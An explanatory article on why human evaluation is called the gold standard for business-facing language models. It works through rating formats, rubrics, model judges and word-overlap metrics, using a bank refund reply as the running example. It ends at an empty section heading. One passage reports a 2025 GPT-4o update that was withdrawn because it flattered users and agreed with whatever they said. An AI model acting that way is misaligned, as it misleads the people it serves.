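# Why human evaluation is treated as the gold standard for business-facing language models, and where its reliability problems lie

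## Human evaluation and what "gold standard" means

Human evaluation means that people read or use a language model's output and judge its quality. Companies use it for open-ended work, such as customer replies, contract summaries and draft reports, where many different outputs would be acceptable. Researchers use it to compare models and to check the scores that software gives to the same texts. They commonly call it the gold standard. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) observes that it still has that standing for long texts, especially in expert fields such as health care and law.

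Suppose a bank has charged a customer twice for one purchase, and she asks its online assistant when she will get the money back. The bank's approved reply is "Your refund will arrive within ten working days." A language model writes two drafts. Draft A, "Your refund will arrive within two working days", is false. Draft B, "We will return the money to you in two weeks at most", is true because ten working days are two calendar weeks, public holidays aside. An employee who knows the refund rule could pick the better draft in a few seconds. But an assistant may send thousands of replies a day, many of them on matters for which no approved text exists, so the company has to choose whom to ask about their quality, what to ask, and how far to trust the answers.

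### Ways of asking

The simplest question to ask a rater (anyone who judges outputs, whether a crowdworker, an employee, a customer or an expert) is whether the bank may send this reply, yes or no. Raters can answer quickly, and the result is a share that a manager understands at once, say 93 replies in 100 fit to send. The format suits a requirement that a reply either meets or breaks, such as giving the right deadline. It doesn't show how good or bad a reply is, so Draft B gets the same yes as a warmer and clearer version would, and a reply with one wrong word gets the same no as gibberish.

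A rating scale, usually from 1 to 5, allows for degrees. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used one. Because each draft gets its own score, a scale can reveal that both drafts are poor. Raters can also score accuracy and tone separately, although someone who likes the wording of Draft A may well mark up its accuracy too. But the meaning of a 3 is unclear, and raters use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where raters judged aesthetic quality rather than text, one rater's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, another in 81%. If the strict rater scores Draft B and the generous one scores Draft A, A can win by more than a point because of the raters rather than the drafts. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how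 to evaluate animated gestures, recommends labelling every step of the scale and showing raters a poor and an excellent example before they start.

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem by asking raters which of two drafts is better, so a generous rater and a strict one can give the same answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how much this helps. A model wrote legal work products for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers judged them. On some tasks the lawyers chose between two versions, and on others they scored each version against a rubric, a checklist of points that experts had written for the task. The lawyers' choices favoured the version of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons and their rubric scores did so in 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against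 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Individual choices by experienced lawyers were right only about two times in three, but pooling them helped a great deal. When the researchers combined all the choices on each task, the resulting order of the three levels had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. However, the better versions were also longer. After rewriting the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' edge over guessing was associated with length. A thorough legal answer often has to be long, so that share is not necessarily all error, but it makes the 66.9% harder to interpret as pure skill at spotting quality.

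A pairwise comparison doesn't measure how good a draft is in absolute terms. If raters prefer Draft B to Draft A, the bank learns that B beat A, but not why, or whether B is good enough to send. The work also grows quickly, because *n* drafts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four drafts need six comparisons and ten need 45. According to *To Rate or Not To Rate*, comparing every pair becomes unwieldy at about four drafts.

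Ranking takes less labour than comparing drafts pair by pair. A rater who puts five drafts in order has settled ten pairs. Gehrmann and colleagues also point to a lighter variant, best-worst scaling, in which the rater picks only the best and worst of a set. With four drafts, this settles five of the six pairs. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the drafts are. The first and second may be nearly identical while the third would prompt a complaint, and the rater would still write down 1, 2, 3.

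The bank needs a free comment to learn that a rater rejected Draft A because "two" should have been "ten". Comments can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to ask about. However, they are slow to read and hard to tally. An empty comment box is also ambiguous, because the rater may have seen no fault or may have been in a hurry.

In practice companies mix formats. Cohere, a company that builds models for businesses, describes its procedure in *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name. Raters see one request and two replies from competing models, in random order so that position does not favour either. They score each reply from 1 to 5, tag common faults if they wish, and then choose among five options running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". One evaluation covers about 800 requests and involves 65 raters on average. The headline figure is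 a win rate, which counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

If a tie counts as half a win, 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses give a win rate of 55%. Two excellent models or two bad ones could produce that figure, so it helps to collect the separate scores as well.

### Judging the text and measuring its effect

All of these formats ask for an opinion about a text. The bank also wants the customer to know when her money will come and have no need to write again. Specialists call asking for opinions of a text intrinsic evaluation, and testing for outcomes like these extrinsic evaluation. Gehrmann and colleagues consider extrinsic evaluation more valuable because it shows whether the text serves its purpose, but it is much rarer. They cite a 2015 survey in which about three quarters of published systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, and their own informal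 look at later papers suggested 90% or more. In 2026, Mei and colleagues still describe human evaluation as usually intrinsic. So when researchers call human evaluation the gold standard, they mostly mean people's opinions of a text.

A customer's opinion of a reply can differ from the reply's effect. A customer who receives Draft A may give the chat five stars, because two working days is welcome news, and then complain on the third. The bank would see the damage if it counted how many customers wrote again within three weeks, or how many complaints it resolved at the first reply. But these counts also reflect things other than the wording. A customer who received Draft B may write again because a payment system failed and the refund came late. Yang and colleagues make the same point about court briefs. The outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of the brief, because a strong brief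 can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. Measuring the effect of Draft A also means sending it to real customers, so someone should read it first.

### Scores without a rater

An automatic metric is a score that software computes without a person judging the output. Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Draft A shares seven of its eight words with the bank's approved reply, while Draft B shares only "will".

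A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, either by following written instructions or after being trained on earlier ratings. In *Command A*, Cohere describes using a panel of model judges to grade qualities such as tone in business tasks, along with simple rules to check things such as word count.

Researchers usually test whether a metric of either kind is trustworthy by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts. This practice, called meta-evaluation, makes human ratings the standard for judging metrics.

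### Two senses of "gold standard"

A gold standard is the reference people use to check other measures. The phrase comes from currency and entered medicine in the twentieth century. In *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020) link its spread to a 1979 editorial in which a physician named Rudd regretted that doctors had no gold standard for measuring whether patients comply with treatment. The phrase has had two meanings since then.

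"Gold standard" can mean the best reference available. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, describe it as "merely the best available one", not a perfect test. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, likewise treats it as the long-established test against which researchers should compare a new one, and suspects that the Olympic gold medal has confused people about the term. The term can also mean the truth itself, or a procedure that always finds it. AMA Style Insider, a medical editing blog, quotes a textbook definition by the physician Hal Sox, the procedure "used to define the true state of the patient". *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a guide to reporting studies of diagnostic tests, equates the gold standard with a "perfect test".

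The history of chlamydia testing shows that a gold standard can be the best reference available for years and still be far from the truth. From the 1970s the gold standard was culture, in which a laboratory put material from a swab onto living cells and looked for the bacterium two or three days later. *Addressing Challenges in Chlamydia trachomatis Detection* (Rodrigues, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports that culture has a sensitivity of 50 to 70%, which means that it misses between 30 and 50 of every 100 infected people. Tests that amplify the bacterium's genetic material have since become the gold standard, and laboratories now keep culture for research.

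Confusing the two does measurable harm, because a fallible standard makes a better test look worse. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) gives a worked example. Take 1,000 infected people and 1,000 healthy ones. The old standard catches 600 of the infected and never raises a false alarm. A new test is right 95% of the time in both groups. Judged by the old standard, however, the new test clears only 970 of 1,400 supposedly healthy people, or 69%. The figure is so low because the new test correctly flags 380 of the 400 infected people the old standard missed, and the comparison counts them as false alarms.

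The same researchers then reanalysed data on 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, a serious bacterial infection. They used a statistical model that allowed for every test to miss cases, and estimated that culture, the gold standard, detected only 60.2% of cases. One antibody test had seemed to correctly clear 73.1% of uninfected patients when judged against culture, but the model put that figure at 97.9%.

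Human ratings can make a correct automatic metric look wrong, as culture did with that antibody test. If raters approve Draft A, and a model judge with the refund rule in its instructions marks it as wrong, a meta-evaluation counts the correct grade as the judge's error. Writers easily slip from one sense of "gold standard" to the other. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking model judges with fewer human ratings, introduces human evaluation as the historical gold standard and mentions that raters disagree. A page or two later, its notation includes a "ground-truth human scoring function", which may stand for a single rater. This is harmless for the paper's purpose of estimating how closely a model judge matches human raters, because the raters are the target by definition. It misleads only when a reader takes a close match as proof that the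 judge's grades are correct. Brodsky and Lichtenstein worry that the phrase "gold standard" creates this "false sense of validity".

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, by the same raters or different ones, give the same result. Even the same rater does not always make the same judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. The researchers excluded the weaker preferences from their later tests of models.

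Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose the bank asks five temporary workers who haven't seen the refund rule which draft is better. All five pick Draft A because it is shorter, sounds definite, and promises the money sooner, and they pick it again a week later. Their judgments are perfectly reliable, but they are wrong if the bank wanted to know which reply is accurate. They may well be right if it wanted to know which reply a customer would rather receive, because validity depends on the question. If the workers then see the refund rule and all switch to Draft B, agreement is still complete, so the bank cannot use the agreement figure to distinguish the informed judgments from the uninformed ones.

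Yang and colleagues note that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface cues only loosely related to quality. A larger panel does not fix this. Pooling many judgements cancels errors that raters make independently, which is probably part of why the lawyers' combined choices did so much better than their single ones. But pooling does not correct a mistake that raters share, so adding fifty workers who don't have the refund rule would just add fifty votes for Draft A.

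Ratings still need some reliability. If raters chose between the drafts by tossing a coin, their choices would not depend on accuracy or anything else about the drafts. But checking validity takes evidence from outside the ratings. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to get it. Evaluators can compare the judgements with an independent fact, or they can deliberately build in a difference in quality and see whether raters find it, as Yang and colleagues did with their three levels. The bank could do the second with little effort by changing "ten" to "two" in fifty approved replies, mixing them with fifty unchanged ones, and counting how many of the false replies its raters catch.

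Raters' judgments about refund deadlines can be checked against the refund rule, which exists whatever the raters think, but there is no such rule for tone or helpfulness. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with questionnaires in which patients report on their own health. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide to judging research on such questionnaires, reports that its expert panel agreed that no gold standard exists for them, except when a shortened questionnaire can be checked against the original long version.

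## The argument for human judgement in business use

Because no rule settles whether a reply is tactful or useful, many companies ask people, and use the answers as the reference for their other measures. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Whether a business output is good depends on its context, such as company policy, the client's history and what is at stake.
2. It also depends on what stakeholders want. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the output, such as the customer, the employee who sends it or a compliance officer.
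3. Automatic metrics do not register context or what stakeholders want.
4. Suitable people do.

So human judgement should be the reference.

Even if all four premises are true, people's judgements could still be wrong. The premises support calling human judgement a gold standard only in the sense that it is the best reference available, and only if no alternative is better. The main alternatives are written criteria, which a program or a model can check, and business results.

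### Context

Draft B, which promised the customer her money within two weeks, is a good answer to a first enquiry. If she is writing for the third time because the bank has already missed one deadline, Draft B may still be true, but an experienced employee would notice that it doesn't mention the missed deadline, and would apologise and explain.

People who build such products give similar examples. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who make products with language models, in fields from law to vehicle voice systems. One works on software that turns clinical conversations into notes, where a single wrong word can reverse the meaning of a report. Another described the problem with using a list of banned words on a music catalogue, where song lyrics contain every word on the list and one artist is called Child Abuse.

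Raters often lack the context too. A rater who sees only Draft B has no basis for scoring it differently for the first-time enquirer and the customer whose refund is late. A metric computed from the text alone has the same limitation, so a badly briefed rater has no advantage over it on this point. Cohere's raters, for example, see a request and two replies, and would learn of a missed deadline only if the request mentioned it.

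This objection does not affect premise 1, but it makes premise 4 harder to satisfy. The employee who handles the account is a suitable rater, but a crowdworker who sees only the transcript also needs a briefing from the bank. The bank can give the same briefing to a model judge.

### What stakeholders want

Suppose a company asks a model to summarise a supplier's contract. The purchasing manager wants the price and the renewal date in five lines, while the company's lawyer wants every clause that limits the supplier's liability. A five-line summary could be accurate and still useless to the lawyer, and the contract alone does not determine which summary is better.

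Stakeholders may not notice that they want different things. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues called a meeting to agree on what her team meant by quality, and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience while she and the engineers had something else in mind. They chose "groundedness", whether the customer's documents support the answer, because it was the option people rejected least.

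Premise 2 is plausible if it refers to what stakeholders would want if they knew the relevant facts. Draft A is a bad reply because it is false, even though the customer would be delighted with it. She would like it only because she believed it. She wants to know when the money will come, and Draft B tells her, so the better reply is still the one that gives her what she wants. This reading of the premise again rules out raters who don't know the facts, such as the temporary workers who hadn't seen the refund rule.

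### What metrics register

Word-overlap metrics compare a reply with a reference text, so the customer's history doesn't affect the score unless the reference changes. Premise 3 therefore follows almost directly from how these metrics work, unless someone writes a new reference for every situation. Thirteen of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had tried automated tests of some kind, including BLEU and ROUGE, and none had found them as reliable as they wanted. One described public benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for his product.

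As a claim about all automatic metrics, though, premise 3 is false, because a model judge can read the refund policy and the customer's file before it grades a reply. How well it uses them has to be tested. A simpler objection is that an employee who knows what makes a reply good in a given situation can write it down, and software can then check it.

### Program checks and rubrics

Programs check some requirements better than people do. Text length is an obvious example, and human judgement should not be the gold standard for it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs and turns them into automatic checks. The participants preferred ordinary code for checking formats, counting things, and requiring or banning particular phrases. Several distrusted their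 own grades on criteria that software could assess better.

Companies already work this way. Cohere does so with word counts, and The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes how companies use conventional programs to grade systems that carry out longer tasks. Spreadsheets suit such checks well. One baseline in *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of automatically written grading criteria, is a program that compares the cells of a finished spreadsheet with the expected ones.

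A program check is reliable only to the extent that its rule matches the requirement. The bank could require every refund reply to contain the phrase "ten working days". This check would catch Draft A, but it would also reject Draft B, which is true, and pass a rude reply that contained the phrase.

When code can't check a requirement, companies can write a rubric for a person or a model judge to apply. The usual argument for rubrics is that small questions are easier to answer than large ones. *KWBench* (2026), a test of models on office work, builds on a finding by OpenAI that models classify specific claims, such as whether a response contains an apology, more accurately than they rate overall quality. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well model judges apply single rubric items, notes that a rubric also shows which requirements an output missed, but that errors on single items carry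 over into the total. If a judge is right on 95% of items and its errors are independent, it would get all 20 items of a rubric right only 36% of the time, although its total score might still be close.

Good rubrics also take expert judgement to write. *PRBench* (2025) describes a set of finance and legal tasks for which experts gave each rubric item a weight. An essential point earns 8 to 10 points, a nice extra earns 1 to 3, and a minor irrelevance loses up to 3. Another expert then marks each item "agree" or "disagree". According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, model judges on one benchmark were about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls expert rubrics the bottleneck. A rubric moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where experts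 exercise it once per task instead of once per output, which can save a great deal of labour but still requires experts.

### Rubrics against overall judgement

A rubric could still replace the rater at the moment of grading if outputs that satisfied its items were always good. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that they often are not. They tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis, and at first tried a detailed rubric for each project. Some work could meet the items but fall short of professional standards, particularly where the requirements were hard to specify, as in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. Evaluators read the brief, compare the system's work with a professional's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, giving written reasons. The majority of three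 evaluators decides, and they rarely disagree on this question.

The finding comes from preliminary trials, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often the rubrics failed. One would also expect checklists to do worst on design work. A refund reply has fewer hidden requirements than an architect's drawings, so the bank might do well with a six-item rubric. The finding does fit with *JudgmentBench*, in which lawyers' choices between two versions tracked the intended quality better than their rubric scores did. But that comparison also changed the format from scoring one text to choosing between two, so it is weaker evidence about rubrics themselves.

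A rubric can fail to determine which of two answers is better, even when every item is right and every score is correct. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers walking and the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric's four items are to name two options, mention the cost, select one option, and use at most twelve words. A passes the first two and B the last two. The rubric doesn't assign weights to the items, so the winner depends on the weights chosen. If the first two items are weighted 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin.

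Model judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict and no weights have been set. Pan, Xia and colleagues gave six models the correct item scores and told them to declare no winner in such conflicts, but the models still picked one in 9% to 81% of cases. Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule on similar inputs. But better reasoning can't supply a missing weight, so someone has to decide how much brevity should count, and on premise 2 that decision belongs to the stakeholders. Experts can record it in weights like those in *PRBench*.

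The same paper also reports a result more favourable to rubrics. In the MultiPref dataset, human raters scored pairs of answers on several criteria and also judged them overall. Pan, Xia and colleagues looked at pairs in which a rater had rated one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. The rater preferred the other answer overall in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the researchers replaced each rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%.

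When criteria don't conflict, a rater's item scores almost fully account for their overall verdict, and raters disagree mostly about how to score the items. The 0.6% may make the rubric look better than it is, since a rater who has already picked a favourite can fill in the scores to match. Either way, the judgement still depended on the rater after it was broken into items.

### Criteria that change during grading

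A company that writes its rubric before grading assumes it knows what it wants before it has seen any outputs. Most participants in Shankar and colleagues' study didn't know this in advance. They were grading a model's lists of the people, companies and other named things mentioned in tweets, and although they needed criteria to grade the lists, they had to do some grading to find out what their criteria were. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output.

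Five participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output whose list included an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift. They doubt that more time would end it, because people adjust their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs.

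Criteria drift is a problem for rubrics that nobody revises. If the bank writes its rubric and never reads a reply, it may not discover that the model ignores earlier messages from the same customer. Criteria drift is also a problem for human ratings. A list with one common noun was bad under the participants' first standard but could be good under their later one, so an output's grade would depend on whether it came early or late in the pile. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output he didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with his earlier grades.

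It is not obvious whether drift is learning or a loss of standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt. It had experts and lay users write criteria before and after seeing outputs, and some of their earlier themes faded once they had read the outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. In the bank's case, the two are fairly easy to tell apart. Raters who notice that no reply mentions public holidays and add a criterion for it have learned something about refunds. But if they begin to accept wrong deadlines because most of the replies contain one, they have only got used to the model's mistakes.

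Shankar and colleagues suggest that evaluators who change their criteria partway through should regrade the earlier model outputs, as teachers regrade earlier scripts after changing a marking scheme. Their study had only nine participants, all experienced programmers, and its task was much narrower than writing to customers. Still, it is hard to see why criteria for tact would be more settled than criteria for proper nouns.

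### Suitable people

Premise 4 is most convincing when the right person notices something that everybody else missed. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had tested a training chatbot with a younger Black woman, who found it patronising, though his team had not. No one had written a criterion for this, and her reaction gave the team a reason to write one.

The argument depends largely on the word "suitable", because people with the wrong background, or with too many things to judge at once, may miss what matters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of grading model answers. The evaluators compressed detailed criteria into a few general impressions and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. If the contract summary's raters did the same, they would be reporting how thorough it looked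 and might never mention the lawyer's missing liability clause.

Some people can judge some aspects of a model's output well. An account manager can probably tell whether a reply suits her client, and a lawyer can tell whether a summary omits a liability clause. Neither is likely to judge well on 15 criteria at once. Companies can test raters before relying on them, for example by planting known errors, but this only shows whether raters catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

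A separate complaint about human judgement is that it doesn't tell a company what to fix. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. If people find a model "patronising", the cause could be its instructions, the persona it adopts or the length of its replies. Numerical scores had the same defect. An interviewee whose team measured groundedness asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, and got no plan beyond watching for trends. This is a serious practical problem, but it is no objection to using people as the reference, because a measure can detect a problem correctly without showing its cause.

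### What companies do

Current practice supports the argument somewhat, though less than the headline figures suggest. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task in several steps using other software. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 described a system in production or on trial with real users. For evaluation, 74% reported using human checking, 52% model judges and 42% rules.

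The abstract's summary, that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", goes further than the data. The evaluation question was in an optional part of the survey, and only 31 of the 86 answered it. They could tick every method that gave them confidence in their system, so the percentages represent about 23, 16 and 13 systems, with considerable overlap. They did not have to say which method they depended on most. The human category was also broad, covering expert review, manual citation checks, crowd feedback and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 86%, but many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks.

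The interviews are more informative about why teams use human evaluators. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of different versions with live users. Regulated fields have little public data, and some teams needed months to collect and label their own. One company that builds voice systems found a standard test impractical because each client had its own tools and local ways of speaking. Coding agents are an exception because their code can be checked with pass-or-fail tests.

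Much of this human checking serves as a safeguard rather than a measurement. In several of the systems, an expert approves each action before it takes effect, as when an engineer reads an agent's proposed repair to a server. This protects the server, but it provides evidence about the agent only if someone records and analyses the engineer's decisions. Teams that used model judges also had experts check the replies judged with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

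An earlier study of Microsoft, summarised by van der Maden and colleagues, found that teams there spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing. Van der Maden and colleagues think that informal checks by people may be a necessary response to unpredictable models, whereas earlier researchers treated the reliance on them as temporary, until better metrics arrived. The practitioners they interviewed found these checks indispensable, but the researchers did not test whether the checks are accurate. Companies may therefore rely on people because people judge well, or because nothing else works.

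### Business results as the reference

A manager could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The bank runs its assistant to reduce complaints and keep customers, not to earn high ratings, and it can count complaints and retained customers. On this view, ratings are useful only for predicting those results, so a company that already has the results doesn't need ratings.

Companies often need to judge a model's work before its business results are known. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, describes an agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. It receives feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. A team that relied on this feedback alone would release new versions without knowing whether the last one worked. A nurse who knows the insurer's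 rules can read a request right away and see that it lacks a test result.

Tests that give quick results may measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the company's standard tests had looked good and that users in a live trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the positive results from users persuaded the company to go ahead. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the trial measured how long people used the model and how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

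This is one case, and it doesn't cleanly compare opinions with results, because a thumbs up is itself an opinion and time spent chatting is very different from a customer's loyalty a year later. OpenAI hadn't asked the experts to look for flattery, and they didn't identify it as the fault. Their unease was mostly about tone, but they noticed a problem that users' short-term reactions had concealed.

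Companies can also use the delay to test their raters. The team with the insurance agent could have nurses rate each request before it goes out, then compare the ratings with the insurers' decisions. If highly rated requests are approved no more often than the rest, the team should stop using the ratings to predict approvals, however experienced the nurses are.

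## Word-overlap metrics compared with human ratings

The argument for human judgement depends on the premise that automatic metrics miss context and what stakeholders want. This is easiest to show for word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries. Researchers have since compared both with human ratings on tasks from technical support to news.

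### How BLEU and ROUGE score a reply

BLEU starts from the share of an output's words that also occur in a reference text. The usual version also measures this share for pairs of neighbouring words and for runs of three and four, so the right words in a scrambled order score lower. Here the reference is the bank's approved reply, "Your refund will arrive within ten working days." Draft A changes only "ten" to "two", while Draft B reads "We will return the money to you in two weeks at most."

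| | Single words | Pairs | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A (false) | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.59 |
| Draft B (true) | 1 of 12 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

The final score is the geometric mean of the four shares, times a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Draft A is as long as the reference, so no penalty applies. Its shares multiply to 0.125, and its score is the fourth root of that, 0.59. Without the penalty, the reply "Your refund" would score very well, since both its words and its only pair match. Each word of the reference also counts only once, so "days days days" gets one match, not three. Draft B scores zero because one of its shares is zero, which makes the product zero. To reduce this problem, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set or add a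 small constant when they score single texts.

ROUGE instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output, although many researchers now combine this with how much of the output appears in the reference. Draft A contains seven of the reference's eight words (ROUGE-1) and five of its seven word pairs (ROUGE-2). Draft B contains one of the words and none of the pairs. A third version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series has seven words for Draft A and one for Draft B.

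The false reply scores higher because both metrics treat every mismatch alike. "Your refund should arrive within ten working days" is true, and it differs from the reference only in using "should" instead of "will". Draft A also differs by one word, but that word changes the deadline. Both replies get the same BLEU and ROUGE scores.

Adding references helps Draft B but doesn't hurt Draft A. Suppose the bank also approves "You will have the money in two weeks at most." Draft B now matches most of its words. But BLEU counts a match with any reference, and the new one contains "two", so all eight of Draft A's words now match individually.

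### Giving credit for paraphrase

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) propose a metric meant to handle paraphrase better than word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. Words with similar uses tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity.

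The calculation pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference and averages those similarities, which gives precision, P. Starting from the words of the reference gives recall, R. The usual score combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore can give Draft B partial credit for "money" against "refund" and for "weeks" against "days". It also handles word order better than BLEU. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The chance that a true paraphrase outscored a false one was 69% for BERTScore and 53% for BLEU, where guessing gives 50%.

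The same tolerance extends to wrong numbers. "Two" and "ten" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably close, and the other seven words of Draft A match themselves almost perfectly. Draft A would very likely still outscore Draft B. The calculation does not identify the number as the word on which the bank's policy depends, and it does not do the simple arithmetic needed to recognise that "two weeks at most" agrees with "ten working days".

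*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a financial example. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.976 against "Revenue increased by 40%" but only 0.964 against "Revenue increased by 3.56%". The software splits "3.56" into three pieces, none of which represents the full value, while "4" is easily matched with "40".

Scores this high are also less impressive than they look, because BERTScores fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them as (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.80. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so the 40% sentence would still score higher.

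### Single outputs and whole systems

Suppose the bank tries five assistants on the same 200 enquiries and has people rate all 1,000 replies. It can test a metric by correlating the metric's scores with the human ratings across the 1,000 replies, which gives a single-output correlation. Alternatively, it can average the scores and ratings for each assistant and correlate the five pairs of averages, which gives a system-level correlation.

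Correlation with human ratings is usually higher at the system level than for individual replies, because averaging cancels errors that vary from one reply to the next. A metric may score a good paraphrase too low and a reply with a wrong number too high, but neither error matters much in an average of 200 replies. Averaging also reduces noise in the human ratings, which would otherwise lower the correlation. But it can't remove an error that always favours the same system. If one assistant paraphrases everything and another copies the approved wording, BLEU will penalise the first on nearly every reply.

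In Zhang and colleagues' data, BLEU's correlation with human judgements of Chinese-to-English translation was 0.98 across 14 systems but only 0.18 across single sentences. For German to English, the figures were 0.97 and 0.42. The difference is partly statistical, because the system-level figures are Pearson correlations and the sentence-level figures are Kendall correlations, which tend to be lower.

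Even the system-level correlation can fall to near zero on a more open task. Zhang and colleagues also report results for 12 systems that captioned photographs. They compared each metric with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was −0.02 for BLEU and 0.09 for ROUGE-L, even though each photograph had about five reference captions. BERTScore's recall component reached 0.89, but its combined score reached only 0.32. A photograph probably allows many more good captions than a German sentence allows good translations.

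System-level correlations also rest on few data points. BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was at least 0.98 for six of the seven language pairs into English but 0.50 for Turkish, which had only five systems. With so few systems, one misplaced system can greatly change the correlation.

A high system-level correlation may also come from easy comparisons. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that researchers usually test metrics on systems of very different quality and then use them to compare systems that are nearly equal. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

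τ = (pairs ordered the same way − pairs ordered differently) / all pairs

A tau of 0.5 means that the metric and the raters put 75% of pairs in the same order. In a survey of summarisation papers, Deutsch and colleagues found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, their best estimate of the metric's correlation with human rankings was close to zero. A company choosing between last month's and this month's instructions for its assistant is usually making a similarly close comparison.

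### Technical support, hotel descriptions and news summaries

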